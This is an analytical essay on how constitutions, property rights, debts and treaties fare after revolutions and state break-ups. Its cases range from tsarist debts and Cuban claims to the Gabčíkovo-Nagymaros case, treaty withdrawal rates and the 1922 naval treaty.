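Afghanistan's 2004 constitution gave men and women equal rights before the law and reserved at least 68 seats for women in the lower house of parliament. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021 and stopped applying the constitution. The next month, their acting justice minister said they would temporarily use the 1964 constitution, except where it conflicted with their interpretation of Islamic law. That constitution also promised all Afghans equal rights and education, but the exception left the Taliban free to deny them.

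In September 2021 the Taliban reopened secondary schools for boys only. In December 2022 they barred women from universities and from most work for aid organisations. Some male lecturers resigned in protest and some male students walked out of their exams, but the ban stayed in place. As in Weingast's game, a ruler who abused only one group was hard to stop.

Afghan women had also lost the institutions that might have helped them. The Taliban removed the more than 200 women who had served as judges and abolished the national human rights commission, despite the 2004 constitution providing for one. Many women's groups had depended on foreign money and protection, which largely disappeared with the old government. Unlike German trade unionists in 1933, Afghan women could not point to a constitution that the regime still formally recognised.

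### The United States, 1870 to 1967

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny citizens the vote because of race. Federal troops and prosecutors enforced it for a few years, until northern politicians lost interest. Southern states then used rules that did not mention race to keep Black citizens from voting. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or interpret a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

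In 1903, the Supreme Court refused to order that Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, be registered to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the white population really intended to keep Black people from voting, a court order would not stop them, and that Giles would have to seek relief from the political branches. The Fifteenth Amendment was still in force, but the Court was admitting that it could not enforce it.

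Over the next sixty years, politics changed while the text stayed the same. Millions of Black Americans moved to northern cities where they could vote. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, founded in 1909, brought one case after another, winning rulings against whites-only primary elections in 1944 and segregated schools in 1954. In 1965, after police attacked civil rights marchers in Selma, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% within two years.

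This fits Chilton and Versteeg's theory only in part. Voting is an individual right, but an organisation spent half a century fighting for it. Securing it also required a change in who held power in Washington.

The Fifteenth Amendment still mattered in 1965 because its second section gives Congress the power to enforce it. The Supreme Court relied on that power when it upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966. Without it, the Act's supporters would have needed another legal basis or a new amendment. Any thirteen states could have blocked a new amendment, and eleven states had belonged to the Confederacy.

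## What happens to property, debts and contracts after a revolution?

A ruler who suspends free speech usually leaves mortgage law alone. Courts still have to decide who owns a house, and nobody can write a new body of law in the first weeks of a revolution. New constitutions therefore often include a clause that preserves existing law. Article 123 of the German Basic Law, translated in the Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, keeps earlier law in force unless it conflicts with the Basic Law. India's 1950 constitution has a similar clause, and Indian courts kept applying the British penal code of 1860 until July 2024.

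Civil codes, which cover matters such as contracts, inheritance and ownership, have outlasted many constitutions. France has kept its Civil Code of 1804 through two empires, two monarchies, the Vichy regime and four republics, and the code's definition of ownership still has its original wording. Germany's code of 1900 applied under the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic and the Nazis, and communist East Germany kept most of it until 1976. But new rulers changed the parts they cared about. The restored French monarchy abolished divorce in 1816, and France did not allow it again until 1884.

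A defeated government's laws can remain valid. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that the Confederate states had never lawfully left the Union. It still accepted those acts of their governments that ordinary life depended on, such as laws on marriage and the transfer of property, so people who had married under the Confederacy stayed married. It rejected acts that aided the rebellion. The Fourteenth Amendment had already barred the federal and state governments from paying debts incurred for the rebellion, so people who had lent the Confederacy money were not repaid.

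The Bolsheviks tried to break more completely with the old law. In November 1918 they forbade judges to cite any tsarist law. Four years later, after letting private trade resume, they adopted a civil code that borrowed heavily from a tsarist draft.

### Acquired rights

In 1815 a Spanish governor granted Juan Percheman 2,000 acres in Florida. Spain later ceded Florida to the United States, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grant in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that when territory changes hands, people change their allegiance but their rights of property "remain undisturbed", and that this would have been true even if the treaty with Spain had not mentioned property. Lawyers call this principle the doctrine of acquired rights.

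A Prussian commission had settled Germans on farms in territory that became Polish after the First World War. Many settlers had signed contracts before the armistice of 11 November 1918 but had not yet received formal title. Poland regarded itself as the owner of the land, cancelled the contracts and moved to evict the settlers, according to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 6* (1923). The Court found that Poland had violated its treaty obligations to its minorities. It added that even lawyers who doubted any general principle of state succession did not think a new sovereign could treat private rights as invalid.

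Two jurists applied this opinion a year later in the League of Nations' *Protection of the Interests in Poland of Danzig Nationals and Organisations* (1924). They advised that Poland had been wrong to cancel the lease of Johann Schauer, a citizen of the Free City of Danzig. But they said Poland could sell an estate that another Danzig citizen had inherited from a German. In the Treaty of Versailles, the victorious powers had made an exception to acquired rights that allowed Poland to dispose of German nationals' property.

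Most international lawyers still accept that a transfer of territory does not in itself cancel private titles. This gives owners limited protection, because the new sovereign can immediately pass a law taking the property, and the Court declined to consider when a state may do that. As colonies became independent, many objected that the doctrine would preserve concessions that colonial rulers had granted. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission, rejected the doctrine in 1969. A 1983 UN convention on state succession to property and debts did not settle the question of private rights, and too few states have ratified it for it to take effect.

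Governments broadly agree that they should pay for property they take. *Reconciling U.S. Property Claims in Cuba* (Feinberg, 2015) points out that even the United States and Cuba agree on this. The United States has demanded "adequate, effective and prompt" compensation since a dispute with Mexico in 1938. Cuba's nationalisation law of July 1960 also provided for compensation, in 30-year bonds at 2% interest, but Cuba was to fund the bonds from sugar sales to the United States, which was already cutting its purchases.

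A revolution within a country raises a simpler legal question, because the state that borrowed money still exists. Under customary international law, a new government inherits its predecessor's debts, even if the predecessor took power illegally. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later, and his successors annulled his contracts. In 1923 the arbitrator William Howard Taft ruled that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had been in effective control. But the Royal Bank of Canada lost its claim because it had known that Tinoco wanted the money for himself.

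### Russia's debts, 1918 to 1996

In February 1918 the Soviet government annulled all the tsarist state's foreign loans. Britain and France replied that no change of authority could release a nation from its obligations. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen, 2023) uses British government archives to trace what followed. Britain had lent Russia £500–600 million for the war, and the Bolsheviks had also confiscated about £200 million of British property. British investors registered 38,000 claims. In France, where the government had encouraged small savers to lend to its ally, holders of Russian debt registered 1.6 million claims worth more than eleven billion francs.

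The Soviet negotiators maintained that their government had inherited the tsar's gold but not his debts. They never explained this in detail, and soon offered to pay part of the debt in exchange for new loans. Denza and Poulsen conclude that Moscow used its legal argument mainly for bargaining.

British investors depended on their government, but it had other priorities because millions of people were out of work and manufacturers wanted to sell to Russia again. In 1921 Britain signed a trade agreement under which the Soviet government accepted liability only for certain trade debts. An English court upheld a Soviet decree that had expropriated a timber factory, because Britain had by then recognised the Soviet government in fact. The doctrine of acquired rights did not protect the factory's owners, even outside Russia.

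The Soviet Union had its own claim against Britain, which had sent about 40,000 troops to support the White armies in the Russian Civil War. British government lawyers privately admitted that the intervention had been illegal. In 1986, according to the Papers Past news report *1917 claims settled*, Britain was claiming £900 million and the Soviet Union £2 billion. The two governments dropped their claims against each other that year, and Moscow let Britain pay private claimants from tsarist deposits held in British banks since the revolution.

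The deposits came to more than £45 million, which Denza and Poulsen estimate was about 2% of what Russia owed British investors and bondholders. By late 1989, property claimants were due to receive a seemingly more generous 30% of the value that Britain's compensation commission had assigned to their claims (Hansard 1989), but those values were not what investors would have had if Russia had paid its debts with interest. Many of the original owners were dead by then, and any British person who had bought a tsarist bond by 14 July 1986 could claim.

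France waited another ten years for a similar settlement. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay $400 million, about 1.3% of the $30 billion that French bondholders had claimed. Russia had reason to settle. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reports that the deal let it issue bonds in France and opened the way for it to join the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, through which it hoped to recover billions from developing countries. A US fund has since sued Russia for $225.8 billion over tsarist bonds, according to IntelliNews' *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit*.

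### Cuba since 1959

Cuba's revolutionary government first seized large estates, many of them American, and in 1960 took nearly all other American property. It then took most private property belonging to Cubans. A US government commission later certified 5,911 American claims worth $1.85 billion. Cuba has paid nothing on them. With simple interest of 6% a year, they now total more than $9 billion, according to Saltman and Zegarra's *The $9 billion issue at the heart of US-Cuba tensions*.

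Cuba has compensated claimants from several other countries, through settlements with France, Spain and Switzerland in 1967, Britain in 1978 and Canada in 1980. The sums were small, and Canada's was only $850,000. Cuba has kept the details from the public, so outsiders cannot work out what share of their losses the owners recovered.

The American claims have become part of a much larger dispute between the US and Cuba. Under the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, lifting the US embargo depends on a new political system in Cuba and on steps towards returning the property or paying for it. Cuba's counterclaims are many times larger than the American claims and include $170 billion for losses caused by the embargo. William LeoGrande, a historian of the two countries' relations, told Connecticut Public (2026) that every US president who has discussed better relations with Cuba has put the property claims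 on the agenda.

Cuba has now proposed a lump-sum settlement, according to elTOQUE's *A Proposal That Could Lead to the End of US Embargo on Cuba*. Individuals hold about 85% of the certified claims, but these are worth only $229 million in total, so Cuba could resolve most of the cases fairly cheaply. Companies hold the remaining claims. Some of them have sued businesses that use confiscated property, which Helms-Burton allows Americans to do. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that cruise lines could be liable for using docks that Cuba had seized, as Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Construes LIBERTAD (Helms-Burton) Act Requirements for Claims on Property* (2026) explains. The claimant had held only a temporary concession, which would have expired before the cruise ships arrived.

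Cuban exiles often lost everything they owned, but the United States won't take up most of their claims. The owner must have been American when Cuba took the property, and most exiles became American citizens later.

### What American claimants recovered elsewhere

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Table of Completed Programs* lets readers compare Cuba with other countries where Americans lost property to a revolutionary or communist government. The awards below exclude interest.

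| Country | Awards | Money available | What claimants received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $70.5 million | $8.7 million | $1,000 plus 9.7% |
| China | $196.9 million | $80.5 million | $1,000 plus 47.5% |
| Ethiopia | $14.4 million | $7.0 million | $1,000 plus 48.6% |
| Iran (smaller claims) | $41.6 million | $57.8 million | 100%, plus 35% of interest |
| East Germany | $77.9 million | $102.0 million | 100%, plus about 50% of interest |
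| Vietnam | $99.5 million | $203.5 million | 100%, plus 80% of interest |
| Cuba | $1,851 million | None | Nothing |

Feinberg puts the Chinese figure at 39%, which is closer to the fund's share of the awards.

The size of the payment had little to do with how radical the revolution was. Vietnam's communist government paid in full because the United States had frozen enough Vietnamese money to cover the claims. Reunified Germany took on East Germany's debts and could easily afford them. The larger claims against Iran went to a tribunal in The Hague, which awarded Americans more than $2 billion, largely from Iranian assets that Washington had frozen during the hostage crisis.

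Czechoslovakia is the most informative case because claimants against it were paid twice. They first received $1,000 plus about 5%. Under an agreement signed in 1982, Czechoslovakia then paid $81.5 million, which provided a further 71%. In return, it got back gold that the Nazis had looted and that the United States, Britain and France had refused to release.

Full compensation is unusual. A study of 69 lump-sum settlements between governments, cited by Feinberg, found that most covered only part of the property's value and often included no interest. Neither this study nor the American figures can show how often revolutions lead to expropriation or default, because revolutions that left foreign owners alone would not appear in them.

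### Eastern Europe after 1989

In Eastern Europe, owners whose claims had been worthless for decades recovered property once their own side controlled the government and wanted to honour those claims. Feinberg describes large-scale restitution as a moral repudiation of the socialist regimes and a sign of a definite return to capitalism. Former owners in East Germany filed about two million claims, and families could reclaim businesses the state had taken as late as 1972.

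Each government decided which former owners would get property or compensation. Germany refused to return land seized under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949, saying that Moscow had made this a condition of reunification. Those owners later got partial compensation. Czechoslovakia returned property taken after the communists came to power in February 1948, a starting date that excluded most of the Germans it had expelled after the war. Hungary gave out vouchers instead of property. They covered small losses in full and larger ones at a declining rate, up to 5 million forints.

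Some claimants waited much longer. In 2012 the Czech Republic agreed to return church property worth about 75 billion crowns and to pay another 59 billion over thirty years. Poland has never passed a general restitution law. After losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, Poland offered people who had lost property beyond its postwar eastern border 20% of its value.

### Which claims did best?

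New rulers were more likely to honor old claims when paying would get them something they needed. Russia settled with France when it wanted access to lenders, and the Bolsheviks brought back much of the old contract law when they needed trade. Cuba also needs American trade and investment, but its present government has less reason to pay because it cannot get the embargo lifted just by paying. Similarly, whether today's shares give their holders a claim on wealth created by AI may depend on whether those in power still need investors.

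A foreign protector helped most when it already held the debtor's money or could threaten force. In 1825 a French fleet made Haiti promise 150 million francs to the planters its revolution had dispossessed, a sum later reduced to 90 million. But American claimants against Cuba have had the world's most powerful protector for over sixty years and have recovered less than Canadian claimants. Protectors also have their own interests. In 1968 Britain used £6 million in gold that the Baltic central banks had deposited in London for safekeeping to compensate its own citizens for £15 million in losses from the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. It repaid the three countries after they regained independence.

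Small, scattered holdings were not safer in these cases, even though they may seem hardly worth the trouble of seizing. France's 1.6 million claims included those of many small savers, whose bonds the Bolsheviks wiped out with a single decree. Stalin took the land of millions of peasant households, and Cuba had taken over most small businesses by the end of the revolution's first decade.

A revolution's property transfers are harder to undo when the property is spread among many new owners. When the French monarchy returned in 1814, it promised to leave confiscated church and noble land with the many people who had bought it, and in 1825 it compensated the nobles with money instead. In Cuba, the housing reform of 1960 gave rented homes to their tenants, whose families now hold the deeds. Feinberg thinks returning property to the exiles on a large scale would be "political suicide" for the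 government.

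## Do treaties survive a change of government or the break-up of a state?

A new government inherits its state's treaties and debts because the state continues to exist. A new state, such as a former colony or part of a country that has broken up, may start without some or all of the old treaties.

### A new government

The Tinoco award, reprinted by the United Nations as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), explains why it doesn't matter how a government came to power. Costa Rica argued that the Tinoco government's acts were void because it violated the constitution of 1871. The arbitrator, Taft, replied that if new governments had to conform to the constitutions they overthrew, no revolution could ever establish one. The United States and Britain had refused to recognise the Tinoco government, but Taft gave this little weight because they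 objected to how Tinoco took power and did not doubt that he held it.

Taft wrote that after a revolution "the same government continues internationally, but not the internal law of its being." A revolution that ends a country's constitution therefore leaves its treaties in force. Taft was ruling on commercial claims, but the legal writers he relied on applied the same principle to treaties, and governments generally accept it.

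A treaty that still binds a state internationally may have no effect in its domestic law. Taft pointed out that if Congress passes a law contrary to an earlier treaty, the US Supreme Court has to apply the law, while an international tribunal would still apply the treaty. A new government can likewise override a treaty at home by passing a contrary law, without formally withdrawing from the treaty.

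### A new state

When one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, lawyers call it state succession. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) sets different rules for different kinds of succession.

| What happens | What happens to the treaties |
|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | It starts with a clean slate. It can join most multilateral treaties by giving notice, but a treaty with one other state continues only if both agree |
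| Part of a state separates, or the whole state breaks up | Treaties that covered the whole territory continue to bind each new state |
| Two states unite | Each one's treaties continue, normally only in its former territory |
| Territory passes from one existing state to another | The old state's treaties stop applying there and the new state's start |

Former colonies were not bound by the treaties their rulers had made for them, because they had not chosen those treaties. When Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) became independent in 1961, for example, it gave itself two years to review Britain's bilateral treaties, after which most would lapse unless it renewed them.

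Boundaries are an exception. A succession of states does not affect a boundary set by treaty, or rights over territory such as the right to use a river, although a new state need not accept foreign military bases. African governments had taken a similar position in 1964, when most of them pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. Many disliked those borders, but changing one could have led to disputes over all the others.

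Few states have joined the convention. *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists 23 parties, none of which is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The convention took effect only in November 1996, after most colonies had become independent and the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up, and it does not normally apply to earlier successions.

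Other states are bound only by those rules that are also customary law. These include the exception for territorial rights, but it is unsettled whether they include continuity after a break-up. In practice, states negotiate which treaties continue. The Czech Republic and Slovakia took on Czechoslovakia's treaties, whereas most of East Germany's treaties lapsed after it joined West Germany in 1990.

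### Lawful ways out

States that want to leave a treaty usually do so under its own withdrawal clause. Some clauses let a state leave at any time, and others only after a number of years or at fixed intervals. Most require a state to give advance notice but not reasons. An easy exit makes states more willing to join, but it also makes relying on each other's commitments riskier.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot unilaterally leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that no party could leave, and North Korea later resumed taking part.

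A state can also end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates something essential to its purpose. If the treaty has more than two parties, all the parties except the one in breach must agree to end it. States cannot drop humanitarian protections because of a breach, so one army's mistreatment of prisoners does not release its enemy from the duty to treat prisoners decently.

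The way out that seems most relevant to an upheaval is Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. A state can invoke it only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

It does not apply to boundaries, or to a change that the state itself caused by breaking its obligations.

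Hungary tested this rule after communism ended. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build two linked dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, amid public concern about the environment, and announced in May 1992 that the treaty was over. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version, which took 80 to 90% of the river's water, and then broke up at the end of 1992. Hungary argued in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997, that the socialist economic cooperation behind the treaty had disappeared, that both countries had become market economies, that the project was less profitable, and that people knew more about the environmental damage.

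The Court rejected all of this. The treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, so the political and economic systems of 1977 were not an essential basis for it. Lower profits had not transformed the obligations, and the treaty already let the parties take account of new environmental knowledge. The Court added that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. In 1973 it had rejected a similar argument from Iceland, which said that increasingly heavy fishing around its coast had ended its duty to let the Court settle fishing disputes with Britain.

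The treaty also survived the break-up of Czechoslovakia. The Court held that it attached rights and duties to a stretch of the Danube, so it passed to Slovakia under the territorial exception. Both sides had broken the treaty, but the Court held that these breaches did not end it, because states could then escape their treaties by ignoring them.

The treaty thus survived the fall of two communist governments, the disappearance of one of the states that signed it and violations by both sides. But the International Court of Justice accepted that there was no longer any point in building the dam at Nagymaros, and told the two countries to negotiate, which they were still doing twenty years later.

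### Three revolutionary governments

Revolutionary governments seldom reject every treaty they inherit. In November 1917, in one of their first decrees, the Bolsheviks renounced the tsar's secret treaties, which included plans to divide up the Ottoman Empire. Leon Trotsky, who ran foreign affairs, published them. In August 1918 the Bolsheviks also annulled the treaties by which Russia, Prussia and Austria had partitioned Poland. But in June 1918 they had promised to respect the Red Cross conventions that the tsar's government had accepted.

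The Bolsheviks treated their own promises in much the same way. In March 1918 they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave up a huge area of the old empire in return for peace with Germany. They annulled it on 13 November, two days after Germany's armistice with the Western Allies, because Germany could no longer enforce it. The Bolsheviks had been in power throughout.

In September 1949, days before they proclaimed the People's Republic, China's communists adopted a provisional constitution that called for the new government to examine each of its predecessor's treaties and recognise, cancel, revise or renegotiate it. In 1952 the government accepted the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, which its predecessor had joined. It rejected the border with India that British officials had drawn in 1914, but in 1960 it agreed to a border with Burma that largely followed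 the same line.

A government can reject a treaty and still act on its terms, as China did with Hong Kong. Beijing regarded the nineteenth-century treaties that gave Britain the colony as invalid because China had signed them under duress, but it left the colony alone for decades, partly because Hong Kong was useful for trade. When the two governments agreed in 1984 that Britain would leave, they set the handover for the date when Britain's 99-year lease on most of the territory would expire. China had never accepted the lease as valid, but everyone already expected the territory's status to change when it ran out.

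Iran's revolutionaries left the Shah's military alliance with Britain, Turkey and Pakistan in 1979. That November they cancelled a defence agreement with the United States and renounced clauses in a 1921 treaty that the Soviet Union had used to justify invading Iran in 1941. But they kept the Shah's 1955 Treaty of Amity with the United States, despite the hostage crisis. Both countries found the treaty useful because it let each sue the other at the International Court of Justice. The United States used it to sue Iran over the hostages, and Iran later used it to sue over American attacks on its oil platforms and, in 2018, over American sanctions. The United States then ended the treaty, nearly forty years after the revolution.

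A revolution can also endanger a treaty by weakening the country that relies on it. In 1975 Iraq conceded part of a disputed river boundary to Iran, which was then much stronger. In September 1980, with Iran's army in disarray after the revolution, Saddam Hussein renounced the agreement and invaded within days. The boundary remained valid under the law of treaties, but Saddam did not accept it again until August 1990, when he had just seized Kuwait and needed peace on Iraq's eastern border.

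The most important treaty Iran inherited from the Shah's government is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ratified in 1970, which bars Iran from having nuclear weapons. The revolutionary government never repudiated it, but in 2003 inspectors confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for years. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had breached its duties to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and members of its parliament called for leaving the treaty.

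By the end of 2025 Iran had still not given the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a member it can claim a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and leaving might have invited another attack. The treaty has therefore stayed in force for Iran through a revolution and two bombing campaigns, but inspectors have lost much of the access they used to check whether Iran was obeying it.

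### The end of the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia claimed to be its continuing state, meaning the same legal person with less territory. The other republics that attended a summit in Alma-Ata on 21 December supported Russia's claim to the Soviet seat at the United Nations. President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN three days later, and Russia took over the seat and its Security Council veto without a vote. In January, Russia confirmed that it would honour Soviet treaties.

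Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's UN membership in the same way, but the other former Yugoslav republics objected. The UN General Assembly decided in 1992 that the country had to apply as a new member, which it did in 2000. Whether a state counts as old or new can therefore depend on whether others accept its claim. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania argued that the Soviet Union had occupied them illegally since 1940, so they were resuming their earlier independence and had not inherited Soviet treaties.

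When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Five months earlier, the Soviet Union and the United States had signed START, a treaty to reduce such weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START. The last three also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

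In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START with thirteen conditions and declared that Ukraine was not bound by its promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parliament wanted compensation and firmer security promises. A deal in January 1994 gave Ukraine fuel for its power stations and American aid. Parliament then dropped its objections, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

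On the day Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If someone broke the promises, the signatories were to consult each other. If Ukraine faced aggression with nuclear weapons, they were to go to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

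Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2014, after protesters had driven out Ukraine's president, Vladimir Putin suggested that if this was a revolution, Ukraine had become a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. Taft had rejected this reasoning ninety years earlier, and Russia had kept the Soviet Union's seat at the UN by claiming to continue the same state. Putin could still use the confusion between a new government and a new state as a pretext.

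The memorandum is a clear example of Powell's commitment problem. Ukraine gave up the warheads for good, while Russia's promises depended on the choices of future Russian leaders. Still, keeping the warheads might not have made Ukraine safer, because it would have had to gain control of them and maintain them at great expense, with both Russia and the United States opposed.

### How often do states leave treaties?

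Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and withdrew from them 1,547 times. States withdrew from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, as expected, since states had had the most time to leave them.

In most five-year periods, treaty withdrawals equalled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications made up to then, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. By comparison, about 3.6% of constitutions end each year. But a low rate of withdrawal is not evidence of compliance, because a state that dislikes a treaty can often ignore it. Some withdrawals also matter very little, because the state is leaving an outdated convention to join its replacement.

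Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counted more narrowly, including only cases in which one state left a treaty while others stayed bound. There were 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. For the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, Schmidt compared how often the remaining members and other states ratified agreements with that state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer such agreements, while states outside the treaty showed no similar drop.

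This suggests that reputation restrains states less than many theories assume. A treaty's other members do respond to a withdrawal, but only modestly, and the rest of the world mostly doesn't. The members' response was stronger when the withdrawal attracted a lot of attention. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects, probably because those withdrawals harmed the other members more.

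Many treaties end because their drafters planned it. Schmidt notes that Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements to study how states design them. She found that states are more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they are unsure how much they will gain or lose from it. A treaty that expires after ten years may have done what its drafters wanted, so researchers can't assume that a short-lived treaty was broken.

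### When allies break their promises

None of these figures separates withdrawals that followed a change of government from other withdrawals. Research on military alliances comes closer to doing this, because it examines what had changed before a state broke a commitment.

Earlier studies had found that states joined their allies in war only about 25% of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell reconsidered that figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) by reading what the treaties required. Many applied only to particular enemies or places, so a state that had promised help against Russia, for example, broke no promise by staying out of its ally's war with France. When they counted only wars that triggered a treaty's terms, they found that states had kept their promises about three-quarters of the time.

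Even that may understate how reliable alliances are. A country will avoid attacking targets whose allies seem sure to fight, so the alliances tested in war are likely to be less reliable than average.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) studied which states broke their promises in alliances from 1816 to 1944. States were more likely to do so if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their word, which Leeds expected because they suffer less for it. In *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun looked at states that abandoned an alliance early, rather than those that failed to fight for an ally. They found a similar pattern, with abandonment more likely after a shift in international power or a change in a member's political institutions.

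Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied changes of leader in which the new one drew support from different groups in society than the old one had. These changes made states that were not democracies more likely to abandon an alliance early, but had no detectable effect in democracies. An alliance is therefore in more danger when a dictator falls than when an ordinary election brings the opposition to power.

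Alliances are unusually demanding treaties because keeping one can mean going to war, so a new ruler has much less reason to abandon a postal convention. Still, the results suggest that the legal rule of continuity is a poor guide to what states do when a treaty is demanding and either the balance of power or the ruler's base of support has changed.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Some recent withdrawals followed coups. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025. The bloc had imposed sanctions on them after the coups and pressed them to hold elections. In September 2025 the three governments also announced their immediate withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, which can try individuals for war crimes. But under the court's statute, a withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice and does not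 cancel duties that arose earlier.

Hungary, under an elected government, also decided to leave the International Criminal Court, which it had helped to found. It gave notice in June 2025, after refusing to arrest Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during a visit. The same party had ruled Hungary for fifteen years, so neither a coup nor a new government explains the decision.

The United States has left the most. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered it to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues. It left without paying them in full. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66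 more international organisations and bodies, including the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change, to which the Senate had given its consent.

Trump did not ask the Senate before ordering any of this. A president generally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but according to *Rejoining Treaties*, historical practice supports the view that a president can withdraw from one alone. The article also argues that the Senate's original consent normally survives a withdrawal, which would let a later president rejoin without another Senate vote.

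States that leave a treaty or an international organisation often return. The Soviet Union and several of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950 and returned within a few years, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and returned in 1966. In both cases the organisation treated the absence as a pause in participation, and the returning states paid part of the dues they had missed. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined three months later under a new president. It has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave for a third time at the end of 2026.

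## Why do arms control treaties collapse when the balance of power shifts?

An arms limit is harder to restore than membership of an organisation like UNESCO. A country that rejoins UNESCO finds much the same organisation it left, but by the time the parties try to revive an arms limit, they may have built the weapons it used to forbid.

Many arms limits fix a ratio between the parties' forces, and a state will accept a ratio if an arms race would probably leave it worse off. Suppose a treaty allows a country 60 warships for every 100 its rival has. If a race would cost a fortune and leave it with only 50 for every 100, it does well to sign. If its shipyards later grow so much that it could expect 80 from a race, the treaty is holding it back. This is Powell's commitment problem again, because the country could not credibly promise when it signed that it would stay once it was stronger. But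 its decision depends on its own estimate of how a race would go, which can be badly wrong.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships, and the navy was taking about a third of Japan's government budget. At a conference in Washington, the Americans proposed that everyone stop. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the British and Japanese liked the idea of a pause but objected to the proposed ratio of fleet sizes. The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. France and Italy could keep 175,000 tons each.

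Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought they needed to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. They got 60%, partly because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for that. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, still saw advantages in the deal because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, which would make it less of a threat. The United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

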